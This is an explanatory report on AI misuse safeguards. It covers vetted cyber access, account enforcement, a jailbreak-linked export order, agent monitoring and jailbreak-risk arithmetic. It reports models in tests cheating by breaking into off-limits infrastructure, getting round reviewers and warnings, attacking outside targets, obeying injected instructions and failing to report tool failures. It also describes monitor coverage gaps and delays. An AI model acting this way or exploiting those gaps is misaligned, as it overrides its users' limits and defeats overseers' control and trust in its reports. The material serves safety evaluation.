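OpenAI sells Astra under one name, with settings that vary by account. Its programme for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak, and the setting for vetted defenders is Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. OpenAI is admitting users in phases and taking steps to keep out high-risk organisations and users in high-risk jurisdictions.

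Individual members must also turn on Advanced Account Security, or they get the standard version of Astra. The requirement makes sense because a vetted account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, and OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes attackers who take over trusted accounts.

OpenAI keeps monitoring vetted users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help for everyone, because someone whose identity has been verified could still go beyond the work OpenAI approved. For example, a real penetration tester could attack a company that never hired them.

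The Daybreak Blue setting raises Astra's completion rates for vetted defenders from 2.4% to 92% on proof-of-concept exploits and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks, known as red-teaming. It also lets Astra complete every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching software flaws. But on a separate, broader test of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completes only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue.

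A better classifier could allow some of the legitimate exploit work that the standard safeguards block, but probably not most of it. The code that proves a flaw is real may be the same code an attacker would use, so OpenAI has to decide what to allow largely based on who is asking.

The 3.5% figure shows that Daybreak Blue is far from a general removal of the safeguards. OpenAI considers it consistent with the programme's purpose of helping with authorised defence and little else. A model could also score badly because it lacks the skill, but that is unlikely to explain most of Astra's result, given how well it does on the other tests.

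The low score is less reassuring about an attacker who passes the vetting. Such a person could stay within what Daybreak Blue permits, get a working exploit without a jailbreak, and carry out the rest of the attack with other tools. The remaining blocks would make it harder to use Astra for the whole attack, but the exploit may be the part the attacker couldn't have produced alone. OpenAI also notes that the exploit-writing results it charted for Astra on 1 September reflect Daybreak Blue access, so vetted users can apparently reach much of the skill that led the company to classify Astra as Critical.

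Mistakenly granting an attacker vetted access gives them more capability with Astra than it did a generation earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sol, vetted access through Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate from 5% to 90% on proof-of-concept exploits and from 8% to 66% on red-teaming. Astra's standard version completes slightly less of this work than Sol's, while its vetted version completes more, so the gap in red-teaming grew from 58 percentage points to almost 70.

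OpenAI is stricter in biology. Its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme is for organisations, and the company reviews both the institution and the intended use before allowing higher-risk dual-use help. This fits its threat model for the High level, in which the attacker is a novice, because someone with little training is unlikely to represent an established laboratory. The review does less to stop a skilled employee from misusing an approved organisation's access, a threat OpenAI also considers.

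### Judging an account by its history

OpenAI hasn't vetted most of its users, so it has to assess them by their behaviour. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately may not block a campaign if the attacker splits it into steps that look harmless.

OpenAI combines several signals to estimate the risk of misuse from each account. Once an account reaches a set level of risk in biology or cybersecurity, the company may give it a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. Warning signs can include repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to get practical help with biology that OpenAI's rules prohibit. The company may also act on dual-use requests if they show malicious intent or seem to be building towards something harmful.

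A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why repetition is informative. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker's account is five times as likely as an ordinary one to set off any given flag. If the flags are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by five:

odds after n flags ≈ 5ⁿ / 10,000

The chance that an account belongs to an attacker is about 0.05% after one flag and about 61% after six. But if an attacker spreads six flags evenly over three accounts, each account has only two flags, and the chance for each is about 0.25%. Account enforcement therefore works much better if OpenAI can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

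Security professionals are an exception because their ordinary work sets off the same flags every day. A tenth flag on a penetration tester's account therefore adds little information beyond the first. For this reason, OpenAI may respond to a risky account by inviting the user to apply for trusted access.

OpenAI can also monitor the account more closely, switch it to stricter blocking, or remove its access to advanced biology and cybersecurity functions. In the most serious cases, it suspends or bans the user. The milder options let the company act on weaker evidence, because closer monitoring does relatively little harm to an innocent user.

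OpenAI applies Astra's stricter refusal boundary to higher-risk accounts and considers more context when monitoring them. Anthropic keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

Enforcement is harder when the user isn't OpenAI's direct customer. Suppose a company builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's API, and one of its 50,000 students uses the app to plan an attack. If all the requests arrive under the company's account, OpenAI can only restrict the whole app or leave the attacker alone. The company can attach a safety identifier to each student's requests, which lets OpenAI trace the behaviour to one student and act against that student alone.

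The system card describes the identifier as something customers *can* include, and its value depends on how well they use it. An app that lets people register again without checks may give a banned user a new identifier within minutes.

OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may flag valuable defensive work. Its description of enforcement for Astra, like the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, contains no figures on how many attackers OpenAI catches, how long they remain active first, or how often it penalises innocent users.

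### The US government's order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't affect the company's other models.

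The Commerce Department issued the order under national-security export controls, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time. The company therefore shut both models down for everyone, including US citizens (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*).

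The government's letter cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Later reports traced this to the Amazon researchers' technique.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made "significant progress" in addressing the risks and could release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. GovCon Wire describes these partners as a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't mention any change for Fable. On 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to the public the next day.

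The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model's hacking capabilities. They could check a short list of infrastructure companies, whereas Fable was open to anyone and depended on classifiers that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed. It is less clear what satisfied the government about Fable. Wingrove and Metz reported on 27 June that nobody had explained what Anthropic was required to do, and Lutnick, in his public statement on lifting the controls, referred to coordination between the company and the government.

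Anthropic objected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* defends the government's concern. Anthropic itself had considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if users could easily get around them, Fable might pose much the same danger.

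That reasoning is sound in principle, but it applies only if the jailbreak reaches the dangerous abilities. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that the Amazon technique didn't reach them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though other researchers could repeat the comparison. Officials may also have had information that they didn't put in the letter.

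Nationality was a poor way to target the risk. An American criminal with the jailbreak would have been just as dangerous as a foreign one, and the order took the model away from foreign security staff who used it for defence. In practice, the order worked as a complete recall. While it lasted, it removed the risk but also blocked every legitimate use.

The order also affected OpenAI. At the administration's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 as a preview for government-approved partners and planned a wider release in the following weeks. The government helped choose the first users before the launch, which avoided a sudden recall afterwards.

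### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because people reach it through servers that the company and its cloud partners control. Once a model's weights are on other people's computers, nobody can withdraw it. Its users don't need an account, so the developer can't verify their identity, review their history or ban them. Refusal training and external filters offer no lasting protection either, just as they offer none when weights are stolen. A developer can delay publishing the weights, but none of the controls described here applies after that.

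The June order illustrates the problem on a small scale. Anthropic (2026) lists Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, among the models that reproduced Fable's demonstration. Throughout the shutdown, anyone with the necessary hardware could have run a model capable of the same task. The task was fairly easy, however, so this doesn't show that Kimi could match Fable or Astra on the difficult exploits that worry their developers most.

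The best downloadable models are now months behind the best closed ones. The gap can differ by skill, so what matters here is the gap for the particular dangerous ability. Suppose it is six months for writing exploits. If a company gives a new model to selected defenders in April, they have until about October before attackers can run an equally good model without restrictions. If the company takes three of those months to decide whom to admit, defenders still waiting lose half their head start.

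This makes slow vetting more harmful than it may seem. It also makes temporary restrictions easier to justify in cybersecurity than in biology. Software companies can use a few months to find and patch many of the flaws that a new model would expose. Vaccines, laboratory controls and checks on DNA orders usually take longer to improve, so a delay that ends before they are ready may only postpone the danger.

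Access controls can still affect how quickly downloadable models catch up. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers (distillation), and it worries that someone could release the resulting models without adequate safeguards. If Fable's classifiers catch such attempts, competitors learn less from Fable and defenders get more time. But the classifiers can't restrict a downloadable model that already gained the ability another way.

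## Monitoring agents for unauthorised actions

Vetting and account enforcement deal with people who want to misuse a model. They do little to stop an AI agent from overstepping its instructions while working for an honest user, for example by using a password it happened to find or deleting files that were in its way. Developers therefore test whether a model breaks rules when it has the chance, then add controls on its actions once it is deployed.

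### What the conduct tests found

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with a second copy of the answer planted as bait in off-limits infrastructure. Reaching this copy required real hacking, about as hard as the easier tasks in the original benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in more than half of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

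In a slightly updated version of the test, Sol attacked the target in 59.6% of runs and broke into it in 53.0%, but solved the assigned problem in only 0.3%. The forbidden route was therefore far more likely to work than the permitted one, which created a strong incentive to cheat. OpenAI's training penalises cheating in general but didn't include exercises built around this test, so Astra's result is some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation.

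Other tests used more ordinary tasks. In one, Auto-review had just blocked a command from Astra. Auto-review is a second model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that checks certain commands before they run. In another test, Astra received an access-denied error or a similar warning. A third gave the agent a browsing task but no internet connection, along with a message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information.

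| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted target | Attacking off-limits infrastructure | 55.4% | 0% |
| Refused command | Retrying it or getting round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Warning | Looking for a way round the restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Message board | Following the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

Most of Sol's failures after a refused command were simple retries, and the warnings mainly concerned low-stakes matters. Even so, a model that regularly gets around warnings in office work is poorly suited to unsupervised access to a company's servers.

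OpenAI introduced its new monitor for outside users with Astra, the model that did better on all four tests. This makes sense because Astra is also better at hacking, so a rare failure could do more damage. Even a score of zero does not rule out rare failures. For example, a model with no failures in 1,000 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. This estimate applies only to tasks that resemble the test.

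The UK AI Security Institute found failures in a related setting when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the challenge. In some runs it created fake identities and tried to get malicious code accepted into open-source software. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

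### How the monitor for outside users works

Misuse classifiers detect prohibited help, whereas OpenAI designed its misalignment monitor to detect actions the user didn't authorise, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. A highly destructive action is often enough to trigger a flag. The reasoning helps in subtler cases, where the actions alone may not show whether the agent made an honest mistake or acted deliberately.

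The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance. Speed is probably one reason. If an agent takes 200 steps and a check takes five seconds, checking before every step would add almost 17 minutes to the task. Some problems also become visible only over several steps. For example, an agent's job may include reading a customer database and uploading files, but not uploading the database.

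OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes. In Codex, auto-review partly addresses this by blocking commands it classifies as unsafe before they run, but it covers only certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment. It could stop an agent from deleting a folder, whereas the monitor might detect the deletion only afterwards, in time to prevent further ones.

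The monitor can automatically pause or end the conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem. OpenAI's severity scale for its employees' coding agents indicates what the company considers serious. Level 3 out of 4 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, switching off a monitoring system or uploading passwords to an unapproved service.

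In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether it is safe to continue. If they continue, the monitor stays on. Letting the user decide makes false alarms less disruptive, but the user may be in a hurry to finish the task and may not understand the risk.

Companies can use webhooks, which are automatic messages between programs, to send alerts from ChatGPT, Codex and the API to their own software. Their security staff can then track and investigate possible incidents in one place. OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it stopped a task, because it has promised some customers that it won't retain their data.

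### Where coverage runs out

The protection depends on how a customer connects to Astra. Outside developers can use either the Responses API or the Chat Completions API. With the Responses API, the monitor can follow a task across requests if the developer uses persistent reasoning, which carries over between requests, or a WebSocket, a connection that stays open.

| How the customer uses Astra | What the monitor covers | What happens after a serious flag |
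|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | The whole task | It can pause the task, and the user may be able to resume |
| Responses API, with persistent reasoning or a WebSocket | The whole task | It can stop the task, and the user can't resume |
| Responses API, with neither | Each request separately | It can send an alert but can't pause the task |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer who uses the Responses API with neither feature may get an alert, but then has to stop the agent themselves. If nobody has set up the webhooks or is watching them, the agent carries on. OpenAI leaves out the Chat Completions API because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. This limitation lowers the risk, but a developer could still write a program that acts on Astra's answers, and the monitor wouldn't check those actions.

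The cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, appear to be another gap. OpenAI gave them the safeguards it designed for the GPT-5.6 generation, before it introduced the external monitor. Neither model attacked the planted target in the hacking test, but in the message-board test Sol followed improper instructions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, whereas Astra never did. OpenAI seems to have based the difference in monitoring on hacking ability, since it classifies only Astra as Critical.

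### Monitoring inside the company

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored some of its own agents, concentrating on internal use of its frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. This monitoring didn't cover every training run or every agent with tools. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. Since 7 August 2026, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, it has also required monitoring whenever anyone uses an Astra model with tools.

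Like the misuse classifiers, the internal system works in stages to limit cost. Activation classifiers check every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find.

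Anthropic estimated that a cheap first filter cut the cost of screening users' inputs more than tenfold. The saving may be smaller for agents, because a long series of actions can be harder to identify quickly as harmless than a single question.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system detects that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

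Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. That could be fast enough to interrupt a long attack, since Astra took 12 hours to write its operating-system exploit. It is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which takes seconds. OpenAI also isolates its research systems from the internet and from one another to limit what an agent can reach before the pause.

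The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, although the figure varies widely between workloads. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added a similar amount, 23.7%. OpenAI describes the computing power used by the external monitor as significant but gives no percentage.

### Written rules as a cheaper control

Some controls, such as confirmation policies, need hardly any extra computing power. A confirmation policy is a set of instructions telling an agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested its policy in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management software. It deliberately made the tasks hard to complete safely, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution.

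| Type of misaligned outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate and cut its unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It did less to prevent data leaks, and made no clear difference to Astra's. An agent can easily recognise that it is about to pay for something, but it may be harder to notice that a document it is attaching contains confidential information, and the agent won't ask first if it doesn't notice.

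OpenAI wrote a stricter policy for dots, always-on agents powered by Astra that it launched in September. Under the policy, dots must not deal with outside agents unless the user asks them to. In the message-board test, dots never engaged with the board, whereas Astra did in 27% of runs in Codex. The surrounding software was also different, so the policy may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI changed the policy again after testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval. The changes fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

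Clearer instructions also greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, attacks on outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges. Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) before the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) afterwards.

Written rules work less well when the limits of a task are implicit. In one of OpenAI's tests, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through. Another test gave them a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. Dots overstepped in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of these violations was severe, and they typically involved carrying information from one task to another or editing a shared document.

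Instructions can also improve how honestly an agent reports on its work. When OpenAI gave models a question that required a search tool and then made the tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of its final answers at maximum effort, compared with 1.6% for Astra. A user who doesn't know that the search failed has little reason to doubt the answer. GPT-6.2 also sometimes failed to report obstacles to its work, and in November 2026 OpenAI added instructions to Codex that made this less common.

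### Why OpenAI relies mainly on alignment

OpenAI considers a model's alignment the main protection against unauthorised actions and says there is no substitute for it. It values monitoring mostly for learning how its models misbehave, and sees the ability to stop them as an extra layer of defence. It wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger the monitor.

The workplace results support this order of priorities, because better training achieved more than a written rule did, at least on these tasks. Astra without the confirmation policy had a misaligned outcome in 3.4% of cases, less than half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy.

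Astra's written reasoning is also less reliable for monitoring than its predecessor's. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* warns that a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better is "exactly the scary combination".

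Even if OpenAI relies on alignment, it still needs monitoring to find out whether its models are aligned. It can test them before release, but it also needs a way to detect failures that the tests missed. OpenAI is therefore investigating alternatives to reading a model's reasoning, including monitors based on the model's internal activity.

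## Testing whether the safeguards are sufficient

Refusals, classifiers, vetted access, account bans and monitors each prevent some harm, and a developer has to decide whether together they prevent enough to release the model. If the model is weak, the developer can argue that it couldn't do much damage even without safeguards, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls an inability safety case. OpenAI can't argue this about Astra's hacking ability, so it has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient, which means predicting how well attackers will do against them.

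### What goes into a safeguards report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides evaluation into five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them, and then judges whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or review it.

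Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an early example of such an argument. It is a redacted version of the internal report behind the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI summarized its internal Safeguards Report for Astra in the system card.

| Part of the argument | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | People with basic scientific training who need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon of mass destruction | Novices making known biological weapons, attackers using Astra against hardened systems, and Astra acting without authorisation |
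| Required performance | "Significant obstacles" on the likeliest paths to harm | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Tests | A public jailbreaking challenge, a bug bounty, automated tests and a trial with 24 novices | Known jailbreaks, automated attackers, four outside firms and SecureBio |
| Remaining risk | Seven ways an attacker might still succeed, with a judgment on each | No separate section in the public summary |
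| Decision | Anthropic finds that the safeguards meet its standard and will reassess them at least once a year | OpenAI's leadership finds them sufficient, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |

Neither company sets a numerical threshold for how well its safeguards must perform. Anthropic says it can't calculate a tolerable failure rate because nobody has solid statistics on how often AI would help someone make such a weapon. Its policy at the time called for models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that a stricter reading would cover every path, but rejected that reading as disproportionate. Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and judged whether it had complied.

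Anthropic is more specific about the remaining risk. It worried most about a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search and that left the model's abilities largely intact. It expected such a jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered other routes unlikely, such as an attacker buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a vetted customer's exemption or stealing the model's weights.

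One day in five to ten is still 37 to 73 days a year. Anthropic found this acceptable because it expected an attacker to need advice repeatedly over weeks or months, as experiments failed. Someone who could save questions and ask them all on one day would be much less affected. Anthropic said it had no confident view on how likely a short period of help was to be enough.

### Anthropic's evidence in 2025

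Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

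Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic counted the useful details in each answer. Averaged over the eight questions, jailbroken answers contained about 70% as many as a helpful-only model's, though on one question they contained slightly more. Part of the gap arose because people stopped working on an answer once it passed, so a patient attacker might have got more detail.

Anthropic measured the effect on people more directly in a trial that gave 24 novices up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another also had a helpful-only model, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group.

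This trial comes closest to measuring what an attacker would gain. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems affected the jailbreak group, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. Anthropic tested only one jailbreak and warned that others might damage the model's abilities less.

Anthropic released smaller classifiers than the ones in the public challenge and tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. Either change could have made them easier to bypass. To check, Anthropic replayed attacks that had succeeded against an early version. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. A replay covers only known attacks, so Anthropic also needed people to keep looking for new ones.

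Anthropic pays people who report jailbreaks through a bug bounty, which in 2025 offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. Someone who earned the top payment for 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour. The bounty is meant to make reporting a jailbreak more attractive than selling it, and Anthropic said it would watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than it paid. A bounty won't persuade someone who wants to use a jailbreak to make a weapon, but it can still help against that person if somebody else reports the same weakness first. In June 2026, Anthropic opened a similar reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

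### OpenAI's evidence for Astra

OpenAI first tested Astra without its classifiers, using prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On severe biology prompts the figures were 98.2% and 10.3%. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were designed to beat its predecessors. However, half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra had probably learned more than how to recognise particular attacks.

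OpenAI then attacked the model and its safeguards together. Regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier rounds, found no material loss of protection. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. Automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and is still testing those protections.

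One part of the automated red-teaming used computing equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 GPU for an estimated 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years. This estimate covers only the computing Astra needed to respond, so the total was larger. The attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find. But attackers that keep trying similar ideas can use a lot of computing time without covering many kinds of attack.

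OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms, which combined human experts with automated tools. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary users can't. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is encouraging, particularly given the extra information they had, but the public summary doesn't include how many hours they worked or how many less serious jailbreaks they found. OpenAI had published the hours and the number of universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex.

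SecureBio's BioTIER test found more gaps. It checks whether a model keeps refusing dangerous biology requests when someone rewords or disguises them. Astra let through about 17% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol did. SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that such answers vary in risk, so the 17% can't be read as the share of requests that produced dangerous help.

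### How severe a jailbreak is

The four firms' result depends on what OpenAI counts as a severe jailbreak. OpenAI first measures how much prohibited behaviour the jailbreak unlocks. If it unlocks any, OpenAI then measures how much of its ability the model retains. For cybersecurity, OpenAI screens jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench, then runs the full benchmark on the promising ones.

Testers need to measure both how often a jailbreak gets the model to comply and how much of the model's ability remains when it does. Suppose one jailbreak works on 90% of prohibited tasks but leaves the model able to complete only a tenth of those it could normally do, so an attacker gets roughly 9% of the model's prohibited capability. Another works on only 20% of tasks but barely reduces the model's ability, so the attacker gets nearly 20%. A test that only counted refusals would rank the first jailbreak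 as far more serious, even though the second gives the attacker about twice as much capability.

Anthropic distinguishes between minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak typically unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin. A narrow one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a four-part severity score, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar scale for the US government.

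| What the scale measures | Anthropic's term | CNAS's term |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily other people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | None |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | None | Depth |

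Anthropic measures capability gain against tools that people already have. The Amazon technique that led to June's export controls would therefore score low, since weaker models could do the same. Officials evidently considered it more serious. A shared scale might have shown whether Anthropic and the officials disagreed about the help the technique unlocked or about how far it could spread, though it wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

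The definition of "universal" can also affect what a developer reports. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its model card for Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. In September, OpenAI said it was also working with other companies on a common rating system.

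### Why the block rate isn't enough

Even a high block rate can leave a persistent attacker with a good chance of success. If the safeguards block a share b of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − bⁿ.

If a safeguard blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Raising the block rate to 99% lowers that chance to about 18%.

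The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much persistence can matter. It succeeded on 78% of requests within 200 tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.75% would be enough to produce that rate. In that case, the safeguards would have blocked more than 99% of individual tries and still failed on most requests.

Real attempts are often correlated, because a request that fails once may keep failing for the same reason. Suppose the safeguards always block half of all requests and block the other half 90% of the time. The average block rate is still 95%, but the chance of getting an answer to a randomly chosen request within 20 tries is about 44%, compared with 64% if attempts were independent. One of OpenAI's tests doesn't assume independence. Automated attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands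 all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which OpenAI ran without the production classifiers.

An attacker who needs many answers faces a much harder task, especially if the developer bans accounts. Suppose someone needs 20 dangerous answers and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working. They will need 400 attempts on average, of which about 380 will fail. If the developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, they will lose about 38 accounts.

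A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection. If it works 80% of the time, the same person needs only about 25 attempts, of which about five are blocked, probably too few for a ban. Safeguards could therefore stop 95% of attempts across all users while barely slowing anyone who has such a jailbreak. An attacker who needs only one answer, such as a working exploit for common software, doesn't need a universal jailbreak or many accounts.

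### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these factors in a single calculation. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets the model to answer in a given time.

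The developer measures bans separately, because constantly banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. It tells the red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks to work out how large that penalty should be.

The next step is to estimate whether the delay would make attackers give up. The expected harm per year is

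R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model available and again with no AI model at all. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

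In this calculation, safeguards work by slowing attackers down. If an attacker makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the extra time spent getting around the safeguards.

For example, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. If red-teamers need 60 days to get that many answers past the safeguards, the project takes 80 days with them. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 80, the safeguards reduce the number who persist to the end by four-fifths.

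Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable threshold, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and a developer could make almost any AI model look safe by choosing favourable values. But the developer has to write those values down, so a reviewer can dispute the number of attackers or their patience, whereas a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" leaves much less to dispute.

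The method suits OpenAI's biological threat model, in which a novice needs repeated help over a long period, but it is much less suited to Astra's hacking. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave open the question of fast-moving threats. Astra needed 41 hours in total to produce a working attack on an official browser release, so a developer that takes a month to respond could be far too late.

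### Red-teamers and real attackers

The weakest step in this argument is using red-teamers to predict what real attackers will do. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red-teaming research should prioritize realistic threat models. Clymer and colleagues assume that the typical red-teamer is more skilled than the typical attacker and has at least equal resources and a strong incentive to succeed. They describe the attacker as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

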